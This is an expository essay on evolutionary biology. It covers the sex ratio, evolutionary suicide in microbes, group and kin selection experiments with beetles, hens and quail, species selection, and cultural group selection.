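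An equal sex ratio slows population growth. If each female produces four offspring, 120 adults produce 400 offspring when 100 of them are female, but only 240 when 60 are. Selection moves the population from the first ratio towards the second and cuts its output by 40%. Parents never gain from producing more daughters during this shift, even though more daughters would increase the population's output.

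The argument holds even when most males never breed. In elephant seals, a few large males father most of the pups, but about half of the pups are male. A son has a small chance of giving his parents a very large number of grandchildren, and on average he gives them as many as a daughter does. The biologist who wrote that males need not be numerous was right that the species could manage with fewer, but selection does not adjust the number of males to what the species needs.

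Strictly, Fisher's argument is about the resources parents put into each sex. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, a parent can raise two daughters on the food needed for one son, and selection favours half as many sons as daughters. The argument also assumes that males compete for mates throughout the population. In some small wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another to mate with their sisters, so extra sons give a mother few extra grandchildren, and she produces mostly daughters.

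### How adaptation can cause extinction

An even sex ratio only slows population growth. Selection can also favour a trait that drives the population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil* (Abs, Leman and Ferrière, 2020) sets out the steps in a model of soil microbes.

The microbes live on dead plant matter, which they cannot absorb directly. They release enzymes that break it down into dissolved food, and any cell nearby can take up that food, whether or not it made any enzyme. Each cell puts a fraction φ of what it takes up into enzymes and the rest into growth. Let *g* be the rate at which a cell would grow if it made no enzyme, which depends on how much food there is, and let *m* be the death rate. In a well-mixed population, a mutant that invests φ′ then grows at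 the rate

(1 − φ′)*g* − *m*.

The mutant's own enzyme production appears here only as a cost, because the food it releases is available to every cell equally.

Suppose all the cells invest half of their intake, so φ = 0.5, and the population is stable. Growth must then balance deaths, so *g* = 2*m*. A mutant that invests 0.4 grows at 0.6 × 2*m* − *m*, or 0.2*m*, and spreads. With less enzyme, food becomes scarcer, until *g* falls to about 1.67*m* and the mutant's growth just balances its deaths. The original type, which puts less into growth, now has more deaths than births and disappears. A mutant that invests 0.3 can then displace the one that invests 0.4 in the same way.

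Each new type of cell can live on less food than the last, but it also releases less enzyme. Eventually the cells make too little enzyme to feed even a population that needs little food, and they all die. Selection doesn't prevent this, because even when the population is close to extinction, a cell that made extra enzyme would feed its rivals as much as itself.

Abs and colleagues simulated small populations of about ten cells at a single site. Without mutation, the populations tended to last for the whole simulation. With mutation, most of the ten runs ended in extinction, although cells that cooperated more occasionally took over for a while by chance.

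*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes two ways that evolution can drive a population to sudden extinction. In many models, the population evolves past a threshold beyond which no stable population size exists, and it then collapses. In the second, less direct route, a predator evolves a broader diet, which makes its surroundings suitable for another species. When that species arrives, the community shifts abruptly and the predator dies out.

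Even in models, evolution does not usually lead to extinction. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that search for places to breed, such as flies laying eggs in fruit. In the simplest version, an animal has young only if it has a site to itself. If the animals settle wherever they land and have many young, crowding wastes most of the sites in some generations, and the population can swing chaotically. Selection favours settling only in empty sites, because an animal that settles in an occupied one has no young. As that habit spreads, the population becomes stable. Here, what benefits the individual also benefits the population, and the model only occasionally led to extinction.

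### Collapsing cultures of bacteria

The clearest experimental test uses *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases protein-digesting enzymes when its cells are crowded enough to detect one another's chemical signals. Mutants with a defective *lasR* gene do not respond to the signals and make none of these enzymes. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew both types on gelatin, a protein the cells must digest before they can use it. The mutants barely grew alone, but when mixed with normal cells they rose from 1% to 4.3% of the population in 36 hours. The mutants are therefore cheats, in the sense used earlier for cells, and the normal cells are cooperators.

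In a closed flask, cheats can stop a population from growing but cannot wipe it out, because the existing cells stay where they are. Lynn and colleagues therefore used a chemostat, a vessel where fresh medium flows in and the mixed culture flows out at the same rate. At the flow rate they chose, a population had to double every 5.8 hours to replace the cells it lost.

Six cultures each ran for about eight days after the flow was turned on. Two began with cooperators only. Their density, measured by how much light the culture scatters, dropped at first and then held steady at about 0.30. The other four began with 10% cheats, and density fell in all of them. Three dropped below the level the instrument could detect, and the fourth, Replicate 2, ended at about 0.05, a sixth of the density of the cooperator-only cultures.

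In the three cultures that collapsed, cheats rose to about 80% and then levelled off. They did not reach 100% because cooperators stop making enzymes when they become too sparse to detect one another. The cooperators then grow as fast as the cheats, but neither type has enough food to keep up with the outflow. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* describes an earlier model in which even an extremely small number of cheats eventually drives the whole population extinct. By the end of the experiment, new mutants that made little or no enzyme had appeared in both of the stable cultures, at 3% and 5%. On that model's assumptions, these cultures would also have collapsed if the experiment had gone on long enough.

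In replicate 2, by contrast, the cheats became rarer and a sparse population survived. Lynn and colleagues suggest that a faster-growing cooperator had arisen by mutation. Adding one to their model lowered the share of cheats, but they did not look for one in the culture. In the other three cultures, eight of the nine enzyme-deficient cells they tested had a greater advantage over cooperators than the original cheats had, so further adaptation there had produced better cheats.

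The experiment shows that selection within a population can destroy it, since the cultures without added cheats lasted and three of the four with added cheats did not. It does not show that this happens often. Lynn and colleagues chose a well-mixed vessel and a constant outflow, and they acknowledge that a starting share of 10% cheats may have been too high for any defence to work.

The same species usually survives cheating when researchers periodically move some of the cells to fresh medium instead. *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (Smith, Cozart and colleagues, 2019) reports that in such cultures *lasR* mutants spread quickly within the first 100 generations and then seem to reach a balance with the cooperators. But *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* found that growth depends on enzyme carried over with the cells at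 each transfer. When the researchers removed this enzyme, the populations soon collapsed.

A second set of experiments uses *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When its cells starve, tens of thousands gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a minority turn into tough spores and many of the others die. Some mutants cannot make the signals this process requires. They form few or no spores on their own, but when mixed with normal cells, they respond to those cells' signals and produce more than their share of the spores.

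Fiegna and Velicer mixed each of three such cheats with cooperators, with the cheat at 1% of the mixture, and put the mixtures through five rounds of growth and starvation. *MyxoEE-2*, an account of this 2001–2002 experiment, reports that some cheats coexisted with the cooperators, while others became so common that few cells could form spores and the population crashed. A crash could eliminate the cheats while some cooperators survived, which makes sense because cheats depend on others to form spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, by Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, reports that whole populations have died out in other experiments. In their own experiments, cheats that had an advantage after growing with plenty of food generally had a smaller one, or none, after growing with little.

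### Evidence from nature

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. Evolutionary suicide occurs in many models, but few biologists have looked for it in the wild, where it would be hard to prove. They would have to show that selection within the population favoured a trait and that this trait, rather than disease or a change in climate, caused the extinction. Fossils rarely preserve evidence of such selection, and nobody can rerun a wild extinction without the trait, whereas Lynn and colleagues could run their experiment without the cheats.

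Some traits seem to help individuals but make extinction more likely. Jablonski's *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) lists large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A large mammal may win more fights and escape more predators, but large species tend to have small populations that breed slowly. A plant that fertilises itself can set seed without a partner. An asexual female has only daughters instead of putting half her effort into sons, which gives her a large advantage over sexual females if her young survive equally well. But her descendants cannot combine useful mutations that arise in different families, so they may cope less well when conditions change.

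Such cases support the claim that selection among individuals can raise a species' risk of extinction. Jablonski calls them only potential examples of suicide, in which the spread of the trait itself destroys the population. Driving alleles did destroy caged mosquito populations, but people had designed those alleles to do so.

### Why most species persist

Species in the fossil record commonly last for millions of years, but this does not require selection to take account of their survival. Selection favours animals that find food, resist disease and raise young, and a species made up of such animals will usually persist. Its survival is a by-product, just as a herd of deer is fast because each deer in it is fast.

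Crowding also helps keep numbers stable. When a population shrinks, each survivor has more food and space, so births tend to exceed deaths again. This happens without any animal restraining itself for the others. The recovery fails in cases like the bacterial cultures, where the members produce the food they all need and a smaller population has less of it.

Even there, cooperators can survive if cheats cannot easily reach them. Abs and colleagues extended their model to a grid of 100 separate sites, in which cells could move only into empty ones. A strain had to live mainly on the food that its own enzymes released, so sites with cheats produced fewer colonists. Cells evolved to use about 20% of their intake to make enzymes when food drifted slowly between sites, but only 2% when it drifted 100 times as fast. If the strains mixed within sites, cheats spread across the grid and the population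 again evolved to extinction.

Soil is less thoroughly mixed than a chemostat, which may be one reason wild populations of enzyme-producing microbes survive. Many bacteria also live in biofilms, layers of cells held together and protected by a sticky material they secrete. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* points out that the signals that switch on production of the shared enzymes also switch on biofilm formation.

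Sudden drops in population can have a similar effect. *Cooperation's Fate* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports work at the Indian Institute of Science suggesting that repeated drops can help stabilise cooperation in *Myxococcus*. If only a few cells start each new group, some groups will by chance contain no cheats, much as a body that grows from one cell begins without them.

Cooperators may also evolve ways to suppress cheats. Infection Control Today's *'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria* (2011) describes an experiment in which *Myxococcus* cooperators did this over 20 cycles of growth and starvation. Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, reviews a mechanism that could keep unrelated cells apart. *Myxococcus* cells exchange membrane material only with cells that have a matching surface protein, and the exchange can deliver toxins that poison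 a recipient from a different family, even though its surface protein matches.

However, a stable mixture of cheats and cooperators can have causes other than policing. Some biologists had proposed that *Pseudomonas* cooperators poison cheats with cyanide. Smith, Cozart and colleagues tested this by pairing cheats with cooperators that could not make cyanide, and the cheats did no better than among normal cells. The cheats also tolerated added cyanide as well as the cooperators did.

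The team's alternative explanation is new mutations. When 99% of the cells are cooperators, a mutation that speeds up growth will almost always arise in a cooperator first, and its descendants can then compete with the cheats. A mutation can also turn a cheat into a cooperator. In Fiegna and Velicer's experiment, a descendant of one of the cheats regained the ability to form spores. Phoenix, as the researchers named it, displaced the original cooperators, and the cheats it descended from could not exploit it.

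Phoenix spread because it left more spores than its rivals, and cooperation recovered as a consequence. Such mutations are no more likely to arise when a population needs them. In the chemostats, one culture may have survived because a useful mutation arose in a cooperator. In the three cultures that collapsed, the fast-growing mutants that Lynn and colleagues found were cheats.

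## When can selection favour what is good for a group?

In the soil model, the enzyme-producing microbes lasted where they lived mostly among other cooperators. Darwin described the general case in 1871, in a passage about human tribes. He thought a moral man would have little or no advantage over others in his own tribe, but a tribe with many such men would have an immense advantage over other tribes. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (Wilson and Wilson, 2008) takes this passage as the starting point of multilevel selection theory. Selection within groups can thus oppose selection between groups, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

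### The Price equation

In this debate, altruists are organisms that do worse than the selfish members of their group, although groups with more altruists do better. For example, two groups might each have ten organisms that reproduce asexually and then die. One group has 8 altruists and 2 selfish members, and the other has 2 altruists and 8 selfish members. Each organism's fitness is 1 + 2 × (the fraction of altruists in its group), minus 0.2 if it is an altruist.

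| | Mostly altruists | Mostly selfish | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Average fitness of altruists | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Average fitness of selfish members | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Offspring of altruists | 19.2 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| Offspring of selfish members | 5.2 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Altruists' share after | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises from 50% to about 57% in the whole population. This happens because most altruists live in the faster-growing group, which leaves 24.4 offspring compared with 13.6 for the other.

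George Price, an American who took up population genetics late in life, published the covariance formula for selection in 1970 and extended it in 1972. For a population divided into groups of equal size, it splits into two parts:

change due to selection = Cov(*G*, *V*) + average over groups of Cov(*g*, *v*).

Here *g* is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism, and *v* is an organism's fitness divided by the population average. *G* and *V* are the averages of *g* and *v* in a group, so *G* is the group's share of altruists. Cov(*G*, *V*) measures how much groups with more altruists out-reproduce other groups. The other term measures how much altruists out-reproduce the selfish members of their own group, and it is negative whenever altruism lowers the altruist's own fitness.

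In the example, the 20 organisms have an average fitness of 1.9. The groups average 2.44 and 1.36, so *V* is 1.284 for one and 0.716 for the other. Each *V* is 0.284 away from the average of 1, and each *G* is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, so the between-group part is 0.284 × 0.3, or about +0.085. The within-group part is −(0.2/1.9) × 0.8 × 0.2 in both groups, or about −0.017. Their sum is +0.068, which is the rise from 50% to 56.8%.

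If each group instead has five altruists and five selfish organisms, the groups no longer differ, so the between-group part is zero. The within-group part is −(0.2/1.9) × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.026, and altruists fall to about 47%. The 20 organisms leave 38 offspring in both cases, so altruism benefits the population as much as before, but its benefits now go equally to both types.

Even in the first arrangement, altruists have only a temporary advantage if the groups stay apart. Under the same rules, their overall share would peak at 70% after five generations. By then the faster-growing group would make up nearly the whole population, and because the share of altruists falls within that group, their overall share would fall too. For the advantage to last, new groups have to keep forming with different shares of altruists. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (Asher, 2025) quotes Okasha's version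 of this condition, which is that groups must reappear regularly over the generations, but new groups need not be the offspring of earlier ones.

### Selection among beetle colonies

Michael Wade, an American biologist, ran the first laboratory experiments on group selection, which he began publishing in 1976. He kept flour beetles in many separate colonies. In one line he founded new colonies only from the most populous ones, and in another only from the least populous. After nine rounds, colonies averaged 178 beetles in the first line and 20 in the second, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

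Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, explains that Wade founded each new colony with beetles from a single old colony. This helped selection between colonies, because pooling the beetles from the winning colonies and distributing them at random would have erased much of the difference between colonies in every round.

*Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reports, from later work on the beetles, that the difference in numbers arose because larvae eat eggs. A larva that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a future competitor, so cannibalism can benefit the cannibal even though it makes the colony smaller. Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism was rarer in the line Wade selected for large colonies and more common in the line he selected for small ones. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*,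 report that individual selection for larger numbers made the next generation of colonies smaller.

Experiments on plants gave similar results. Goodnight grew thale cress in nine populations of 16 and let the three with the largest average leaf area found the next generation. Leaf area responded to this selection. When he instead chose the largest-leaved plants within each population, leaf area did not increase, and *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that leaves became smaller. The likely reason is that some plants grew large leaves by stunting their neighbours, and their offspring stunted one another when grown together.

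Goodnight reviewed a dozen laboratory studies and found a response to group selection in every one, usually larger than biologists had expected from the classical models, which assumed that each gene has a separate effect and that these effects simply add up. In one of his own experiments, the response depended on interactions between species, which those models left out. He kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole mixed colonies, either for the number of beetles of one species or for the rate at which they left. The colonies responded, but all the differences between the selected lines vanished when he separated the species. When he gave each species an unselected strain of the other as a partner, the differences in leaving returned but the differences in numbers did not.

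The numbers therefore depended on a match between two selected partners. Choosing whole colonies kept the partners together, whereas choosing individual beetles could not have produced the match directly, because no beetle carries the genes of both species.

Groups can also differ when each one starts with a huge number of organisms. In an experiment that D. S. Wilson describes in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he and William Swenson added six grams of the same blended soil, containing millions of microbes, to each of many pots of sterilised soil. They grew plants in the pots, then used soil from under the largest plants to start one new set of pots and soil from under the smallest to start another. The pots began almost identical, but some soon grew mats of algae, and over several rounds the two lines diverged in how well plants grew.

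### Muir's hens

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried to breed hens that didn't need trimming. He housed hens in cages of nine, all daughters of one father, and kept or rejected whole families based on how the cage performed. Mortality fell from 68% in generation 2 to 8.8% in generation 6, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. D. S. Wilson reports that annual egg production rose 160% in six generations, and much of that increase must come from more hens surviving to lay.

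Accounts of this experiment differ on what Muir compared the hens with. Wilson describes a parallel line, bred from the best layer in each cage, in which egg production fell and the hens attacked one another incessantly. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, also say that the hen work compared individual with group selection directly. But Ellen and colleagues, who include Muir, mention only the unselected hens and, in generation 7, a commercial line, both of which had worse plumage than the selected hens when all three lived in shared cages. The fall in mortality is not in doubt, but the collapse of a parallel line, which popular accounts emphasise most, is a weaker basis for argument.

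Breeders have a measure that explains why choosing the best layer can backfire. A hen's total breeding value is

*A*<sub>D</sub> + (*n* − 1)*A*<sub>S</sub>,

where *A*<sub>D</sub> is the heritable effect of her genes on her own output, *A*<sub>S</sub> is their effect on the output of each cage-mate, and *n* is the number of hens in the cage. Suppose a hen lays 10 more eggs than average but costs each of her 8 cage-mates 2. Her total breeding value is 10 − 16 = −6, so breeding from her tends to lower the flock's output, although she has the best record in the cage. A hen that lays 3 fewer eggs than average and lets each cage-mate lay 1 more has a total breeding value of +5.

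Ellen and colleagues used measured genetic effects to predict how selection would change survival in crossbred hens. Long-lived birds among these hens tend to shorten the lives of their cage-mates. The table shows the predicted change in survival, in days per generation, at a standard strength of selection.

| Breeder selects | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
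| The longest-lived hens | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| The longest-lived groups | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

Individual selection does not always backfire. In the purebred hens they studied, the estimated link between a bird's own survival and her effect on others was slightly favourable, and every method had a positive predicted response. With unrelated cage-mates, the response turns negative only if

Var(*A*<sub>D</sub>) + (*n* − 1)Cov(*A*<sub>D</sub>, *A*<sub>S</sub>) < 0,

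which requires that genes good for their carriers be bad enough for everyone else.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel tested the effect of relatedness in Japanese quail. They selected two lines for weight at 43 days, counting dead birds as weighing nothing. They kept both lines 16 to a cage and chose parents by the same method, but housed one line in families of half-siblings and the other among unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

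Their genetic estimates explain the gap. The variance in birds' effects on their own weight was 24.6, while the variance in total breeding values, which includes effects on 15 cage-mates, works out at about 223. Most of the genetic variation a breeder could use was therefore in the birds' effects on one another. A bully's victims in a mixed cage belonged to other families, so the harm hardly counted against the bully, but in a family cage they were half-siblings, and their low weights counted against the family.

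### Groups outside the laboratory

In all these studies, experimenters decided which groups would reproduce. The results prove that selection between groups can work, but they provide little evidence of how often natural conditions allow it. According to Muir and colleagues, conditions most favour such selection when groups are small, members are closely related, few migrants move between groups, and failed groups die out completely. Many biologists think this combination is rare.

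Goldsby and colleagues measured the effect of migration between groups using digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. A program ran faster if it performed one of five logic tasks, and the hardest task gave the largest gain in speed, so selection within a group favoured that task. At regular intervals, the researchers held contests between groups and copied those that performed the widest variety of tasks. Without these contests, groups performed fewer than one task on average. With the contests and no migration, they averaged 4.5 of the five. The average fell to 3.0 when 5% of offspring landed in another group, and to 2.1 when 20% did. Making the interval between contests ten times longer lowered the average much less, from 4.7 to 3.9.

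Theorists have also become less dismissive of Wynne-Edwards. Wilson and Wilson describe a simulation in which animals signal when crowded, and restrained breeders breed less in response. Animals that ignored the signal had more young but tended to exhaust their local food and die out. The restrained type survived because animals and food spontaneously became patchily distributed. The simulation shows that Wynne-Edwards's idea is coherent when animals' movement is limited, but it does not support his interpretation of starling flocks, for which he never compared selection within and between groups.

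*Experimental studies of group selection* reports that field studies have found group selection in wild plants, insects and birds, often as strong as selection among individuals. These studies typically record how an organism's survival or reproduction varies with its own traits and those of its group. They measure selection acting now, within one generation. To show that a trait evolved because it helped groups, a biologist would also have to show that groups differed in heritable ways and that selection between groups had prevailed for many generations.

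### Is kin selection a kind of group selection?

The hens in Muir's cages were sisters or half-sisters, so some biologists told D. S. Wilson that the experiment was about kin selection. He answered that relatedness was the same in both lines he described, so it could not explain the difference between them. But the quail experiment shows that relatedness mattered a great deal. Wilson's answer and the quail result can both be true, because relatedness is one of the things that make groups differ.

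The two-group example makes the connection exact. An altruist raises its group's share of altruists by a tenth, which adds 0.2 to the fitness of each of ten members, itself included. The total benefit *b* is therefore 2, and the cost *c* is 0.2. Let *r* be the fraction of the total variance in altruism that lies between groups. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the variance between groups is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so *r* is 0.36. The two parts of the Price equation then add up to

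(*rb* − *c*) × 0.25 / 1.9,

which is +0.068, as before. Altruists increase when *rb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule. With half altruists in each group, *r* is zero and the rule gives the fall to 47%. If organisms formed many groups of ten at random, *r* would be about 0.1, because each altruist makes up a tenth of its own group, and altruists would exactly break even.

This calculation does not involve ancestry. Goodnight points out that any process that makes groups differ raises *r*, and family life is only the most familiar one. In Sober and Wilson's statement of the equivalence, altruism has the higher inclusive fitness if and only if selection between groups is stronger than selection within them. The breeders' formulas contain the same equivalence. In Ellen and colleagues' expression for the accuracy of selection, swapping the weight a breeder gives to cage-mates' performance with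 the relatedness of the cage-mates leaves the numerator unchanged.

In *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), E. O. Wilson and the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita argued that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions, such as weak selection and effects that add up, and that ordinary models of natural selection do not need it. They also held that close relatedness was a consequence of insect societies rather than their cause. In a 2011 reply in *Nature*, more than a hundred biologists maintained that the general theory requires none of those assumptions, and pointed to its successful predictions about sex ratios and about workers that destroy each other's eggs.

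Both sides were partly right about the mathematics. Hamilton's rule with fixed costs and benefits assumes that effects are additive. The general version avoids this assumption by defining *b* and *c* as statistical averages over the current population. It holds very widely, but *b* and *c* can change as the population evolves, so the rule may predict only the next step. The critics' claim about insect societies is weaker, given the evidence for ancestral monogamy.

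Multilevel theorists also disagree among themselves about how to measure group selection. Sober and Wilson discuss zebra herds that run at different speeds. Within each herd, every zebra runs at the same speed, and a zebra's survival depends only on its own speed. All the variation is between herds, so the Price equation assigns all the change to group selection, which seems wrong. Sober and Wilson answer that a herd is a group in the relevant sense only if its members' speeds affect one another's fitness.

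The main alternative, contextual analysis, estimates how fitness depends on an organism's own trait and, separately, on its group's average. In the two-group example, it gives an effect of −0.2 for being an altruist and +2 for the group's share of altruists. For the zebras, it gives no group effect. But it also has an odd result if every nest fledges exactly four chicks and larger chicks outcompete smaller ones. No nest does better than any other, yet contextual analysis indicates group selection, because a chick of a given size does worse among large nest-mates. Thies and Watson (2019) trace such conflicts to different assumptions about what causes fitness. Both methods give the same total change, so we cannot choose between them by counting offspring.

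Asher writes that in 2025 resistance to group selection was softening and acceptance that it is useful in theory was growing, but argument continued over how to interpret it. He also argues that Fisher, whom later writers often cite against group selection, accepted some forms of it. Supporters still complain that biologists wrongly think the theory lacks evidence. Maynard Smith thought the remaining argument was about "what words we should use to explain our model". That is fair for cases like the two groups, where either method gives 56.8%, but the choice of words still affects what people look for. For example, a breeder who thinks only of individual records may never measure how a hen affects her cage-mates.

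### Williams' Principle

Sober and Wilson reject Williams's view that group adaptations don't exist, but they accept his standard for identifying them. They call this standard Williams' Principle, which says that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. In Williams's example, a herd of fast deer has no group adaptation for speed, because selection acted only on individual deer.

Adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, but such selection is not sufficient. Suppose groups with more altruists do slightly better than other groups, but selfish members do much better than altruists within each group. Altruists could then disappear even though selection between groups favoured them throughout. Sober and Wilson therefore ask how common a trait would become if selection acted only between groups, and how common it would become if selection acted only within them. An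 outcome at or near the first frequency is a group adaptation, and one at or near the second is an individual adaptation. A stable population with about half altruists and half selfish members is a compromise between the two.

By this test, altruism in the worked example would become a group adaptation if groups kept re-forming with *r* at 0.36, because altruists would keep increasing until they made up the whole population. Tolerance in Muir's hens is also a group adaptation, although a breeder did the selecting.

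In 2009 the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen proposed a different standard. They hold that a group is a unit of adaptation only in special cases, whereas an individual always is, because selection leads individuals to behave as if maximising inclusive fitness. Sober and Wilson object with an example in which each group consists of identical clones, and some groups are wholly altruistic and others wholly selfish. Selection cannot act within a group because its members do not vary. If altruism takes over, it does so entirely through differences between groups, yet Gardner and Grafen's standard counts it as an adaptation of the individual as well.

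The objection holds if "adaptation" means the differences on which selection acted, which is how Williams used the word. Gardner and Grafen are closer to asking which unit looks as though it has a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four questions that biologists have argued over as if they were one question about "the" unit of selection, and this dispute looks like another case of that confusion.

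### Selection among species

In the beetle and hen experiments, a group's success was the number of offspring its members left. Success can also be the number of new groups that a group produces before it dies out, as in species selection. Jablonski gives the example of geographic range. Ranges vary between species, widespread species tend to survive longer than local ones, and related species have more similar ranges than chance would produce, so range is to some degree heritable. Range is a property of the species, not of individual organisms, and Jablonski reserves "species selection" in the strict sense for traits of this kind. The broad sense, used here, also covers traits of organisms, such as body size, that change how often species split or die out.

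Self-fertilising plants are among the best evidence that selection can favour what is good for a group. Many flowering plants reject their own pollen, but mutations often disable this system, and plants that can fertilise themselves then spread through a species. In *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility* (2010), Emma Goldberg and colleagues found that species in the nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes, diversified faster if they rejected their own pollen. The rate at which these species split into new ones exceeded their extinction rate by a larger margin.

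This can preserve a trait that selection within species keeps removing. In an invented example, 100 species reject their own pollen and 100 can fertilise themselves. Over some long period, splitting and extinction increase the first group to 130 and reduce the second to 90. Twenty of the 130 then lose the ability to reject their own pollen, which leaves 110 species in each group. Half of all species still reject their own pollen, even though every species that changed lost that ability.

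Maynard Smith noted a related pattern in animals, where asexual species are, with few exceptions, scattered within large groups of mainly sexual ones. If asexual lineages lasted as long as sexual ones, more of them should have grown into large, old groups, so the pattern is good evidence that they tend to be short-lived. The usual explanation is that they accumulate harmful mutations and adapt too slowly to parasites and predators. The pattern is weaker evidence that sex persists because it benefits the species, since parasites could also give sexual females an advantage over asexual ones in the same population.

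Fisher thought sex might be the only trait that had evolved for the advantage of the species. Asher quotes his two reasons for considering selection among species weak. Far fewer closely related species compete with one another than there are individuals in a single species, and a species lasts vastly longer than an individual. If an insect species breeds once a year and survives for a million years, there is time for a million rounds of selection among individuals but only about one among species.

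A wing requires a long series of small improvements. For species selection to build one, each improvement would have to distinguish some species from others, and the species without it would have to die out before the next could spread. Jablonski accepts that sorting among species is generally too slow for this, but adds that it can determine how many species have wings once selection among individuals has produced them. Migration easily undoes selection between groups, but it is a smaller problem for selection between species because few genes pass between them. Chance is a larger problem, because many groups of related species have only a few members, and one or two unlucky extinctions can eliminate a trait that was helping species to survive.

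## Does selection build or preserve civilisations?

Civilisations, meaning societies with cities, governments and specialised occupations, are much rarer and much younger than species. The first cities appeared between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, a little over 200 human generations. That is long enough for an allele to spread if it benefits the people who carry it, as the allele for digesting milk in adulthood did in Europe, but an allele that helped a city survive would mostly benefit other people.

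Suppose an allele makes its carriers spend time working on the city's drains, which leaves them with 1% fewer surviving children. The drains give everyone 20% more surviving children. Because carriers and non-carriers benefit equally, the 20% gain doesn't change their relative fitness, and the allele declines as fast as it would if the drains were useless.

Cities with many such people might outlast other cities, but migration quickly removes genetic differences between groups. In the earlier example, altruists made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Ignoring selection, if a tenth of each group moves to the other every generation, the shares become 74% and 26% after one generation. After ten generations, the gap falls from 60 percentage points to about 6, and the fraction of the variance that lies between the groups falls from 0.36 to 0.004. Cities attract people from a wide area,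 and conquerors often absorb the people they conquer.

Genetic selection has no tendency to produce civilisations or protect them. It did supply abilities that civilisations depend on, such as language, but these spread among people who had no cities. They spread because they helped their carriers survive and reproduce.

### Inherited customs

The best argument that selection builds large societies is about customs. The theory of cultural group selection, developed mainly by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson, updates Darwin's passage about tribes. People learn customs from those around them, groups differ in their customs, and the customs of successful groups spread. A successful group may grow and replace its neighbours, the neighbours may copy it, or people may leave badly run groups for better ones and adopt the customs there. Only the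 first of these processes resembles the selection of beetle colonies.

Migration mixes customs less than it mixes genes. A migrant keeps her alleles but can adopt local customs, and her children learn from their playmates. If everyone who moved between the two groups did this, the gap would stay at 60 points. Newcomers conform partly because people tend to copy the majority and partly because neighbours punish offenders. When punishing someone takes little effort and being punished does serious harm, punishment can preserve almost any custom, whether or not it is useful.

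Punishment also changes which behaviour benefits the individual. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, raid other peoples for cattle. If a man shows cowardice on a raid, others of his age group beat and fine him (Handley and Mathew, 2020, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*). A Turkana man may therefore lose more by hanging back than by fighting. Where a custom is enforced like this, following it is not a disadvantage within the group, so competition between groups only has to favour groups with one enforced custom over groups with another.

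### How much peoples differ

Researchers measure differences between groups with a statistic called *F*<sub>ST</sub>, which is the between-group fraction of the variance, called *r* in the two-group example. Hamilton's rule then becomes

*F*<sub>ST</sub> × *b* > *c*,

so cooperation spreads only if the group's total benefit is more than 1/*F*<sub>ST</sub> times the actor's cost.

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath used World Values Survey answers and genetic data to compare neighbouring countries, and found that the cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> was about ten times the genetic one. Handley and Mathew later asked 759 people from four Kenyan herding peoples about 49 norms on subjects such as raiding, crime and family life. The table compares their results with the largest genetic value from a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

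| What differs, and between whom | *F*<sub>ST</sub> | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, between Congolese ethnic groups | at most 0.002 | at least 500 |
| Norms, between sections of one Kenyan people | 0.002–0.058 | 17–500 |
| Norms, between Kenyan peoples | 0.087–0.215 | 5–11 |

Competition between these Kenyan peoples could spread a custom that gave the group 20 times what the individual lost by following it. An allele with the same effects would decline among the Congolese groups.

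Selection between groups has less scope in some other places. Within modern countries, differences between ethnic groups account for only about 1–2% of the variation in cultural values, so for this kind of selection to favour a custom, its benefits would need to be 50 to 100 times as large as the losses it causes. Customs can also change gradually with distance, and drawing a line around a "group" then exaggerates how separate it is.

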